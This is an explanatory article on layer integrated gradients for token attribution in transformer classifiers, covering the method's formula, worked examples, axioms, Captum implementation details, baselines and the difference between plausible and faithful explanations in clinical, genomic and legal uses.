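# Token attribution with layer integrated gradients: what domain experts can check and what it misses

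## What a token score claims and what an expert could check

Token attribution is a way to explain a prediction by a neural network that classifies sequences, such as sentences, patient histories or stretches of DNA. It gives each unit of the input a number for its share in that prediction. A common way to compute these numbers is layer integrated gradients, which is available for PyTorch models in the open-source library Captum. Researchers often show the numbers as a heatmap, with stronger colour behind higher-scoring units, and ask a domain expert whether the coloured units make sense. The expert's answer may or may not be evidence about the network, depending on what the numbers measure. Understanding what they measure requires some knowledge of how a network turns text into a prediction.

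### From a clinical note to a probability

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) uses a short, invented hospital note to study explanation methods. In the note, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease arrives with chest pain and shortness of breath. Her blood shows raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the doctors plan to admit her for observation. The researchers ran the note through a classifier that predicts whether a hospital stay will be long. The classifier is a transformer from the BERT family of language models, and they had trained it on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones.

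Before the network processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Standard BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer words into pieces. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, found that BERT's tokenizer keeps "diabetes" whole but splits "hypertension" into "hyper" and "tension", and the overdose drug naloxone into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e". Their own model, whose vocabulary comes from biomedical text, keeps all three words whole. Attribution methods score each piece, so a physician who knows naloxone well would still have no basis for judging the score for "xon".

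Every vocabulary entry has an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller standard BERT) that the network learned in training. The network looks up each token's embedding and adds numbers that encode the token's position. This turns the note into a table with one row per token, which a stack of layers then revises. In each layer, a token's new row is a weighted mix of transformed rows from the previous layer, with weights computed separately for each input. The row for "pain" soon carries information from "chest", and by the last layer any row can depend on the whole note.

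What remains is arithmetic. Many classifiers take the final row of a marker token at the start of the text, multiply its entries by learned weights and add up the products. The sum is the logit, the model's raw score for a class, which can be any positive or negative number. Where a two-class model has a single logit z, the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a logit of 1.25 gives about 0.78. The curve flattens at both ends, so adding 1 to the logit raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 in the middle of the scale but only from 0.98 to 0.99 further up. An explanation of the logit can therefore differ from an explanation of the probability. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation library that uses the logit by default, because the usual conversion for several classes makes each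 class's probability depend on the scores of all the others.

### Gradients and attributions

The gradient for a token is a list of slopes, one for each number in the token's embedding. If raising one number in the embedding of "pain" by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.002, the slope for that number is 0.2. Software can compute the gradients for all tokens in a single backward pass through the network.

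A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but a heatmap reader wants to know the effect of the whole token, and no other word in the vocabulary is only a tiny change away from "pain". Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the slopes along a path from an uninformative baseline to the real input, then multiplying by the difference between the two. Layer integrated gradients does the same at a chosen layer. For text, this is usually the embedding layer, where each row still belongs to one token. Adding up the results within a row gives the token's attribution, a single number whose sign shows whether the token pushes the output towards the class in question (positive) or away from it (negative).

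Other attribution methods also score each token, but their scores can disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods, including integrated gradients, on one film-review sentence and one BERT classifier. A method based on the size of the gradient gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two others gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients placed it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier had tied the actor's name to a verdict could therefore find support in one heatmap and contrary evidence in another. It is safer to treat an attribution as a hypothesis about the model than as a measurement of it.

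### Who computes the scores

Many users of the method work in medicine. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) built a BERT-style model from a dataset of 75 million patients. Its tokens are codes for diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and laboratory tests, with each test result sorted into one of ten percentile bands. They took a hypothetical patient with a 60% predicted risk of losing control of her asthma and coloured every code in her history by its integrated gradients score. *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy* describes applying layer integrated gradients to radiology reports and merging the word pieces back into whole words.

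In genomics, the tokens are short stretches of sequence. *MEDNA-DFM* (2026) applies layer integrated gradients to a model that predicts methylation, a chemical mark on DNA. *DNAMotifTokenizer* (2025) averages integrated gradients scores over test sequences and compares the highest-scoring tokens with motifs (recurring patterns) that biologists already knew from other work.

Court records are a newer application. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a transformer on 2,533 criminal cases from one US city to predict what would happen at the next hearing. Each of their scores covers a whole component of the input, so it is coarser than a token score. The clerk's notes received an average attribution of about 111, compared with 42 for the charges.

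### Relevance, reliance and justification

Among the tokens that scored high for worsening asthma in the study by Du and colleagues was a laboratory measure of kidney function, the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine. A reader of that result could come away believing any of three things:

- **Relevance:** the ratio bears on asthma in actual patients.
- **Reliance:** the model used the token to make its prediction.
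- **Justification:** the model was right to use it.

A model can rely on a token whose relevance to the disease is doubtful, and Du and colleagues explain how. Doctors order urea and creatinine panels mostly for patients already in hospital, so the token may reflect where and why someone ordered the test, with no direct link to the lungs. Whether the model is justified in relying on the token depends on where it is used. Being in hospital may be a good predictor where ordering habits stay the same, but a misleading one in a clinic that runs the panel on everybody.

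Relevance is the only one of these that an expert can judge from a heatmap alone, and even there the heatmap adds little. A cardiologist who sees "troponin" highlighted in the note about chest pain can confirm that troponin matters in such patients. She would confirm this even if another word were highlighted, because her judgment comes from her medical knowledge, not from the scores.

Finding out which words a network relies on takes an experiment on the network. Miok and colleagues masked random parts of their invented note 500 times and recorded the output each time. One version had lost "troponin", "kidney" and "dyspnea" (the note's word for shortness of breath) and no longer made grammatical sense. The classifier's predicted probability of a long stay was still 0.778. Text this garbled is unlike anything in the training data, so the result is a poor guide to how the model handles normal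 notes. But it shows that the model could make a confident prediction without the words a physician would probably have picked out.

An expert's objection is just as hard to interpret as her approval. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) studied a model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. Averaged over five training runs, the filler "uh" scored slightly against dementia. Earlier research had linked fillers to cognitive impairment, so a clinician might well call that score wrong. The model may have learned a quirk of a small dataset, or the score may have misrepresented a model that used "uh" sensibly or hardly used it at all. The clinician can't tell which from the colours, and Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that the attribution does not justify treating "uh" as evidence against dementia.

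Justification requires the most evidence, because reliance must be settled first, and then data from outside the heatmap is needed on outcomes for other patients or hospitals and on error rates for different groups. It can also require a judgement about what a decision may legally or ethically be based on. Rosen and Culotta changed the recorded race of defendants, kept everything else fixed, and found that the predicted probabilities moved by 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.0032 when they changed the number of prior cases. This is better evidence about reliance than a heatmap. They note that it does not establish equal performance across groups, since they did not measure error rates by race.

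A model can also be wrong about the same token in different ways. For the asthma task, Du and colleagues evaluated a variant that kept the laboratory tests but dropped their results. Its ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.676, against 0.682 for the full model, and the error ranges overlapped. So for this prediction, the results seem to have added little to what the model could get from the rest of the record, including which tests were done. A lung specialist who explains why a high value makes sense may be explaining something the model barely used.

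### Faithfulness and plausibility

Drawing on earlier work, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and these are the standard terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An expert who compares highlighted tokens with her own knowledge of what is relevant is assessing plausibility, not whether the model relied on those tokens. Neither term covers justification, since a faithful explanation may describe a model that is right for bad reasons.

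Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Expertise in the subject does not provide that understanding of the model. They add that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but false explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

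Applied work still conflates the two properties. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, on the coding of clinical documents, states that two mathematical axioms behind integrated gradients "ensure" that the attributions are faithful. The axioms constrain the formula but leave open choices such as the baseline, and Bastings and colleagues found that such choices can considerably change how well a method identifies the tokens a model uses. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies, which do not always give consistent results. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful everywhere, and would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs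 a given method is faithful enough to use.

The most common proxy is the deletion test, in which researchers remove or mask the highest-scored tokens and measure how much the prediction changes. If removing random tokens changes the prediction at least as much, the scores probably don't identify what the model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are plausible but unfaithful. It highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who work with this system would do better at their task, because they could trust the answer when the heatmap looked sensible. They would also wrongly believe that the model had used the highlighted words. Neither users' approval nor an improvement in their decisions would expose the problem.

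A faithful heatmap can also look like nonsense to a domain expert, and such a case is easy to build. Bastings and colleagues added meaningless tokens to film reviews and let them determine the labels, with one token always marking a review as positive and another as negative. Models trained on a mixture of ordinary and doctored reviews classified at least 99.7% of fully doctored test reviews correctly, while models trained without these tokens scored 50% on the same reviews, no better than chance. The first group must therefore have been using the artificial tokens, so a heatmap that ranks such a token highest is faithful, even though a film critic would see no meaning in it.

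Something similar happens with real documents. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, extracted the passages that best accounted for a classifier's predictions on European Court of Human Rights cases. One technique searches for fragments that preserve the prediction when kept and damage it when removed. It did much better than random selection on both tests of faithfulness, but in seven of ten cases a legal expert found that its fragments neither supported the outcome nor were sufficient to decide it. Many were broken snippets, such as nouns without verbs or stray dates. The technique's good scores are partly built in, because it optimises for much the same things that the tests measure, and ten cases is a small sample. The expert's verdict could mean that the technique described the classifier badly, or that it described the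 classifier fairly well and the classifier bases its predictions on such fragments.

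## How layer integrated gradients computes a score for each token

### Why a single gradient is not enough

The simplest gradient-based score for a token would take the slopes at the real input and skip the averaging. That score fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, show the failure with a tiny network that has a single input:

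f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient assigns the input a score of 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a popular variant, also gives 0.

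Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true change in the output. Potts (2022) ran the example in Captum for a Stanford course and got the same two answers, 0 for gradient times input and 1 for integrated gradients.

Real classifiers level off too. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50 and about 0.01 at 0.99. If the explained output is the probability, every token's gradient is about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.50, even if the tokens move the logit just as much. The plain gradient is therefore smallest for the most confident predictions, which are often the ones people want explained.

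### The formula

Let F be the model's output for one class, x the input as a list of numbers, and x′ the baseline. The attribution for the i-th number is:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for number i along that line, and the factor in front is the change in that number from baseline to input.

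Computers replace the integral with a sum over m points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1…m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points because its output curves more sharply along the path.

For text, x is the whole table of embeddings. A sentence of 26 tokens in the smaller standard BERT has 26 × 768 = 19,968 numbers, each with its own attribution. All the numbers change together, so at α = 0.5 every token is halfway between its baseline and its real value. The method never runs the model on a sentence in which one word is fully present and the others are absent.

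### A worked example with two tokens

A model small enough to calculate by hand shows what the formula does. Suppose the input has two tokens, A and B, and each embedding has two numbers. Token A is (a1, a2) = (1, 2) and token B is (b1, b2) = (2, 0). The baseline is zero everywhere, and the logit is:

F = a1 + a2 × b1

The logit is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for the real input and 0 for the baseline, so there are 5 points to share out.

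The slope for a1 is always 1. The slope for a2 equals b1, and the slope for b1 equals a2. On the path, a2 and b1 are both 2α, which rises evenly from 0 to 2, so each slope averages 1. The slope for b2 is 0 because b2 has no effect. Multiplying each average slope by the distance travelled gives 1 × 1 = 1 for a1, 1 × 2 = 2 for a2, 1 × 2 = 2 for b1 and 0 for b2. Token A therefore scores 3 and token B scores 2, for a total of 5.

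Gradient times input uses the slopes at the end of the path, where a2 and b1 both have a slope of 2. It gives A a score of 1 + 4 = 5 and B a score of 4. The total is 9, almost twice the actual difference, because the method counts the full product for both tokens.

The sum approximation also adds error. The formula above uses the slope at the right-hand end of each step, and the slopes here rise along the path, so the result is too high. With 4 steps, the points are at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the average slope for a2 and b1 is 1.25 instead of 1, and the total is 6. With 50 steps, the total is 5.08.

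| Method | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, right-hand sum, 4 steps | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, right-hand sum, 50 steps | 3.04 | 2.04 | 5.08 |
| Deleting one token at a time | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The last two rows show deletion and Shapley values for comparison. Deleting A (setting it to zero) lowers the logit from 5 to 0, and deleting B lowers it from 5 to 1. Shapley values add the tokens to the baseline one at a time in every possible order and average each token's change to the logit. A adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 3. B adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 2.

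The scores 3 and 2 do not show that 4 of the 5 points exist only when both tokens are present. A model with the logit 3 × (A is present) + 2 × (B is present) would get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for a test to compare attribution methods but concluded that none could be trusted. For example, if the output barely changes after someone removes the highest-scored pixels of an image, the attribution method may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data. So they wrote down properties that they thought any reasonable attribution method should have, and chose this formula because it has them. They call these properties axioms, though each is narrower than its name suggests.

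The first part of **sensitivity** requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the ReLU example. The second part requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on, such as b2 above. Neither part covers the usual situation with text, where the input differs from the baseline in hundreds of tokens and nearly all of them have some small effect on the output. So a score of zero does not prove that the model ignored a token.

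**Implementation invariance** requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, however they are built. For text models, "every input" includes points between the embeddings that no text can produce, so two models that agree on every possible text can still receive different scores. Suppose two tokens each have a one-number embedding that is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. One model computes a × b and another computes a × b². They agree on every text because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, but they differ at the in-between values on the path. With both words present and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives scores of 1/2 and 1/2 for the first model and 1/3 and 2/3 for the second. This doesn't violate the axiom, because the two functions are not identical for all numbers.

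**Linearity** means that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, each token's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for those models. If a hospital averages the logits of five networks that share an embedding layer, a token's score for the average is the average of its five scores. Likewise, a token's score for the difference between two classes' logits is the difference between its scores for each. Converting logits to probabilities is not linear, so rescaling logit scores does not turn them into probability scores.

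**Completeness** requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). The scores are therefore measured in logit points, and users can check the calculation by adding them up. Completeness does not show whether the scores are assigned to the right tokens, because a rule that always assigned the whole difference to the first word of the input would also satisfy it.

**Symmetry** applies to two features that can be swapped without ever changing the output. If their values are equal in the input and equal in the baseline, they must receive equal scores. This rarely applies to words in a transformer, because their position and neighbours affect the output. PyPI's *Transformers Interpret*, the documentation for a package that explains text classifiers, scores the sentence "I love you, I like you" for positive sentiment. The first "I" gets 0.28 and the second gets 0.12, which does not violate the axiom.

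Integrated gradients satisfies all five properties, but so do some other methods. Sundararajan and colleagues cite earlier economics research on dividing the cost of a shared project, and report that only path methods satisfy all four of implementation invariance, the second part of sensitivity, linearity and completeness. Path methods add up gradients along a path from baseline to input. The paper then proves that the straight line is the only single path that also respects symmetry. The other methods that satisfy all five, such as Shapley values, average over several paths.

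Sundararajan and colleagues include an example where integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree. The function is min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path between them, x1 is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives x1 the entire change of 1 and x2 nothing. Shapley values give each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but it makes a considerable difference to someone reading a heatmap, because integrated gradients gives x2 a score of 0 even though setting x2 to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

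The axioms rule out certain errors, such as the zero in the ReLU example, but they still allow several defensible ways to divide the same total. The paper's conclusion that they rule out artifacts of the attribution method is therefore too strong.

### The algorithm in Captum

A token enters the network as an integer, its row number in the vocabulary. Captum's *FAQ* points out that software cannot take gradients with respect to these integers, and a path between them would be meaningless anyway, as token 2,000 is not halfway between tokens 1,000 and 3,000 in any useful sense. Layer integrated gradients starts the path one stage later, at the output of a chosen layer. In Captum's source code, the calculation goes like this:

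1. Run the model on the real input and record the output of the chosen layer. For the embedding layer, this is the table with one row per token.
2. Run the model on the baseline and record the output of the same layer.
3. Compute a series of intermediate tables, each equal to the baseline table plus a fraction α of the difference between the two tables. The default number is 50.
4. For each intermediate table, run the model on the real input again, but overwrite the layer's output with the intermediate table before the next layer receives it.
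5. Run a backward pass from the model's output to the intermediate table, which gives a slope for every number in the table.
6. Multiply the slopes from each step by that step's weight, add them up over the steps, and multiply the result by the real table minus the baseline table.

The result has the same shape as the layer's output, so the 26-token sentence comes back as 19,968 separate attributions.

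The weights in the sixth step depend on the integration rule. The right-hand sum in the worked example is a Riemann sum. Seldon's *approximation methods*, part of the documentation for another explanation library, notes that Riemann sums use steps of equal size. Captum's default is Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights. With n points, it is exact whenever the slope along the path is a polynomial in α of degree 2n − 1 or lower. In the two-token example, a single point at α = 0.5 gives the scores 3 and 2, while the right-hand sum still overshoots with 50 points. A transformer's slopes are not polynomials, so some error remains.

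The user must choose which output to explain, a decision that is easy to overlook. The gradient is computed for a single number, so for a classifier with several classes the user must name the class. In Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial on a model that finds answers in a text, the code takes the highest of the logits for where the answer could begin. The highest logit can move to a different position along the path. The scores then explain how high the maximum is, which is not quite the same as explaining why the model predicted the word "to" as the start of the answer.

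The other decision is the baseline, which the user supplies as token numbers rather than embeddings. If the user supplies none, Captum uses token number 0 throughout. In standard BERT, this is the padding token, which brings short texts up to a fixed length. Its embedding is not all zeros, so the default differs from the zero embedding that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text. Using a different baseline can change the scores.

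The tutorial's baseline replaces every word with padding but keeps the special markers at the start of the input and after each segment. Each marker therefore has the same row in the real input and the baseline, so the difference in the sixth step is 0, and so is the marker's score. Because this zero comes from the choice of baseline, the heatmap will leave the start marker blank even if the classifier computes its logit from that marker's final row.

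Overwriting a layer's output also assumes that the network uses the layer only once per run. Captum's *FAQ* warns that for a layer used several times, the scores generally refer to its last use. A user in the forum thread *LayerIntegratedGradients throwing error when using BART* ran into a related problem with BART, a summarisation model with one part that reads the document and another that writes the summary. Captum inserted a table with the length of the summary where the network expected the length of the document, and the program stopped with an error.

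### The convergence delta

Because exact scores must add up to F(x) − F(x′), the software can measure how far its approximation is off. Captum calls this number the convergence delta:

delta = (sum of all attributions) − (F(input) − F(baseline))

In the two-token example, the right-hand sum has a delta of 6 − 5 = 1 with 4 steps and 0.08 with 50 steps. Captum reports the delta in the units of the output, so its size matters only relative to the output difference being explained. An error of 0.08 is small for a logit difference of 5 but serious for one of 0.1.

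A small delta is necessary for accurate scores but does not guarantee them, because errors for different tokens can cancel. Suppose the logit is a² − b², where a and b represent one token each, both equal 2, and both have a baseline of zero. The exact scores are 4 and −4. A right-hand sum with 4 steps gives 5 and −5. Each score is off by 25%, but the delta is 0. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the individual scores would reveal the error.

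When the delta is large, the standard advice, given in PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, Captum's package page, is to use more steps. Sometimes that has no effect at all, and the source code explains why. Transformers usually receive an attention mask along with the tokens, a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions the network should ignore. The mask goes straight to the later layers and never passes through the embedding layer. Suppose a user treats it as one of the inputs and gives it a baseline of its own, for example one that hides all the padding. Captum then runs the baseline in two different ways:

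- On the path, it reruns the model on the real input and overwrites only the embedding layer's output. The mask is the real one at every step, including those closest to the baseline.
- For the delta, it runs the whole model on the baseline from scratch, with the baseline's own mask.

The scores add up to the difference between the real input and the baseline embeddings under the real mask, but the delta compares them with a different number. With more and more steps, the delta approaches

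F(baseline embeddings, baseline mask) − F(baseline embeddings, real mask)

and this gap does not depend on the number of steps. To see it in the worked example, add a term 0.4 × m to the logit, where m is 1 under the real mask and 0 under the baseline mask. The real input now has a logit of 5.4 and the baseline still has 0. The scores remain 3 and 2, since m is 1 along the whole path and has no slope in the embeddings. The delta is 5 − 5.4 = −0.4, whether the user asks for 50 steps or 5,000.

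These scores are accurate for a comparison in which the mask stays fixed. The user asked for a comparison in which the mask changes, and the scores leave out the 0.4 points that come from that change. The tutorial avoids the mismatch by passing the mask as an additional argument, which Captum keeps the same in both runs. Any other input that bypasses the chosen layer can cause the same problem. For example, the position numbers bypass the layer if the user picks only the word-embedding table.

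### From thousands of numbers to one score per word

A heatmap shows one number per token, so the 19,968 attributions must be reduced to a couple of dozen. Captum's *FAQ* suggests adding up the attributions in each token's row, as the worked example did for a1 and a2. Adding preserves completeness, but it lets opposite effects cancel. A token with +4 in one dimension, −4 in another and 0 in the rest gets a total of 0, the same as a token with 0 in every dimension.

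In the tutorial, the tokenizer splits "empower" into "em" and "power", and the code scores them separately. Someone who wants a single score for the word can take the sum, mean or maximum of the pieces' scores. Only the sum preserves the link to the change in the output. The mean divides the word's contribution by its number of pieces, which depends on the tokenizer and not on the word's effect. The maximum keeps only the highest score and drops the others, including any that count against the prediction.

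The method of combining the scores of a word's pieces can decide whether the word looks important. In another example from PyPI's Transformers Interpret page, a model judges whether a passage answers the question "How many people live in Berlin?" The passage gives the population as 3,520,031, which the tokenizer splits into six pieces with scores between −0.02 and 0.16. Their sum is 0.240, about the same as the score for "inhabitants" (0.239). Their maximum is 0.163, and their mean is 0.040, about the same as the score for "has". A reader would conclude from the sum that the model used the population figure, but from the mean that it made little use of it.

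The sum also has a weakness. Rare words break into more pieces, which can add more small scores to the total, some of which will be noise. In a clinical text, this could favour drug names over short everyday words. The sum is still the better default because it has a clear meaning as the word's share of the difference in output. Anyone reporting a ranking of words should state the merging rule and, when the ranking depends on a long word, give the scores of its pieces.

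The last common step is to normalise the scores. The tutorial and Transformers Interpret both divide each token's score by the L2 norm of all the scores in the text, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023), which proposes a variant of the method for language models, also normalises scores across the text. Normalising makes heatmaps easier to colour because every score falls between −1 and 1, and it doesn't change how the tokens rank by score.

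Dividing by the norm also removes the unit. In the two-token example, the norm is √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.61, so scores of 3 and 2 become 0.83 and 0.55. Their sum, 1.39, doesn't match any change in the model's output. An input with scores of 0.03 and 0.02, where the tokens hardly moved the logit, would produce the same heatmap. In the "I love you, I like you" example, the squares of the published scores add up to 1, as they should after this step, but the scores add up to 2.08. This sum can't be a change in probability, which is never more than 1, and it isn't the change in the logit either.

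The tutorial nevertheless prints such a total next to each heatmap under the heading "Attribution Score", giving 1.43 for the start of the answer and 2.00 for the end. After normalisation, the total depends only on how the scores are spread, so the higher figure does not mean the evidence for the end is stronger. The total is largest when all tokens have the same positive score, when it equals the square root of the number of tokens. It falls when a few tokens dominate or when positive and negative scores offset each other. The code passes the convergence delta to the same display in its original units, so the delta cannot be compared with the total.

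Normalised scores also can't be compared between classes, patients or documents. Transformers Interpret scores a short film review for seven emotions and gives "hated" 0.85 for anger and 0.73 for sadness. Each emotion's scores are divided by their own norm, so "hated" may have raised the model's output for sadness by more than its output for anger. To allow such comparisons, a researcher can save the raw sums with F(x), F(x′) and the delta, and normalise only the copy used in the figure.

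### What the scores cost

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* measures each method's computation in passes through the model. Integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per step, however long the text is. With the default 50 steps, a 200-token clinical note takes 50 of each, plus a few forward passes for the recorded tables and the delta. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so the whole calculation takes about as long as 150 forward passes.

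Deleting one token at a time takes one forward pass per token and no backward passes. The same note needs 200 passes, which is slightly more computation than integrated gradients, but a 20-token sentence needs only 20, which is much less. Integrated gradients is therefore faster than deletion only for long inputs. Limited memory can reduce this advantage further, because Captum processes all 50 intermediate tables at once by default. The user can split them into smaller batches, which takes longer but leaves the scores the same, or use fewer steps, which makes the approximation worse.

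Shapley values take far more computation. The exact calculation covers every order in which 200 tokens can be added, and even a program that evaluated each combination of tokens only once would need 2²⁰⁰ forward passes, a number with 61 digits. In practice, people sample some of the orders. Each takes 200 forward passes, so 25 orders take 5,000, more than 30 times the computation of integrated gradients.

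These differences add up over a whole test set, and 10,000 notes at 50 steps each already require half a million forward and backward passes. Checking a finished heatmap takes much less compute. Deleting each of the ten highest-scored tokens in a note, one at a time, takes ten more forward passes. In the min(x1, x2) example, deleting each input in turn would take two passes and would show that the input with a score of 0 matters as much as the one with a score of 1.

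## How the baseline, the layer and the path change the scores

Integrated gradients divides the difference between a model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. The analyst chooses the baseline, the layer at which to divide the difference, the path from the baseline to the input, and the output to explain. Two analysts explaining the same prediction can therefore rank its tokens differently without either making a mistake.

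### What stands in for an absent token

A black image is a natural baseline for an image classifier, but text has no obvious equivalent. Analysts choose among several text baselines, and the meaning of "absent" depends on which one they use.

| Baseline | What fills each position | What "absent" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | An embedding made of zeros | No word at all, which ordinary training texts never contain |
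| PAD | The filler that brings short texts up to length | Empty space after the end of the text |
| UNK | The token for anything the tokenizer cannot represent | A word that the model cannot identify |
| MASK | The token that hides words during BERT's pretraining | A word that the model should guess from its context |
| Mean embedding | The average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | A blend of every word, which may resemble none of them |

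The choice of baseline matters because the method multiplies a token's average slopes by its distance from the baseline. A token whose embedding lies close to the baseline therefore tends to get a low score, even if the model depends on it. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* recommends MASK for this reason. It argues that training never adjusts PAD's embedding, so it could lie near some words and far from others, whereas MASK has learned to stand in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also recommend MASK, but they suspect that training does change PAD's embedding.

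Software also influences the choice of baseline. PAD, UNK and MASK are the easiest to use in Captum because each has a token ID. To use a zero vector or a mean embedding, the user can replace the embedding layer with Captum's interpretable version and supply the embeddings directly. A demo on Hugging Face offers only UNK and PAD.

The two-token example shows how much can depend on the baseline. The logit was a1 + a2 × b1, with token A at (1, 2) and token B at (2, 0), and a baseline of (0, 0) for each token gave A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. Now change each token's baseline to (0, 1). The baseline logit is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, as before, so there are still 5 points to share out:

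- For a1, the slope is 1 and the distance is 1, which gives 1.
- For a2, the slope (b1) averages 1, but the distance is now only 1, which gives 1.
- For b1, the slope (a2) now averages 1.5 and the distance is 2, which gives 3.

The fourth number, b2, still has no effect. Token A scores 2 and token B scores 3, so the ranking has reversed. In general, a baseline of (0, c) gives A a score of 3 − c and B a score of 2 + c. The baseline logit is 0 for every c. At c = 3, token B gets all 5 points.

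A common check on a baseline is that the model's output for it should be near zero. Sinha Roy and Kundu take this check from the original paper on integrated gradients, and both MASK and PAD pass it. For texts of 25 to 100 tokens, they measured baseline outputs between 0.05 and 0.08 with MASK and between 0.69 and 1.12 with PAD, but for a single token the output was about 1.4 with both. If the baseline output is zero, the scores add up to the model's output for the actual text. The check does not test how the method splits that total among the tokens.

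### What tests of baselines have found

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* compared PAD and MASK as baselines with a deletion test on sentences from film reviews. The test masks the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. For standard integrated gradients on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average fall was 0.251 with PAD and 0.445 with MASK.

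A later comparison found the opposite. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The paper compared zero, PAD, MASK and mean baselines on about 4,700 tweets, film-review sentences and personal stories. MASK consistently did worst, both in tests that removed the top tokens and in tests that kept only those. The differences were small but statistically significant, and the other three baselines performed about equally well.

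The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither shows that one baseline is best in general. An analyst who wants to justify a baseline has to test it on the model in question.

Aghababaei and colleagues also measured the approximation error, which is the convergence delta divided by the output difference. The MASK baseline had the lowest error, even though it did worst on the deletion tests. A small delta is therefore weak evidence that the baseline was a good choice. When the researchers increased the number of steps from 50 to 1,000, the error shrank until about 300 steps, but the deletion results hardly changed. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* had found much the same for BERT, where going from 50 to 250 steps cut the average delta from 0.304 to 0.055 but changed the deletion result only from 0.345 to 0.352.

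Some newer models are trained on inputs that can also serve as a baseline. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a text generator trained to fill in masked tokens. Training masked a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from none to all, so it included fully masked blocks. Madsen and colleagues use MASK as the baseline because the model has learned to treat it as "no information at this position". They argue that zero and PAD have no such meaning for ordinary next-word models.

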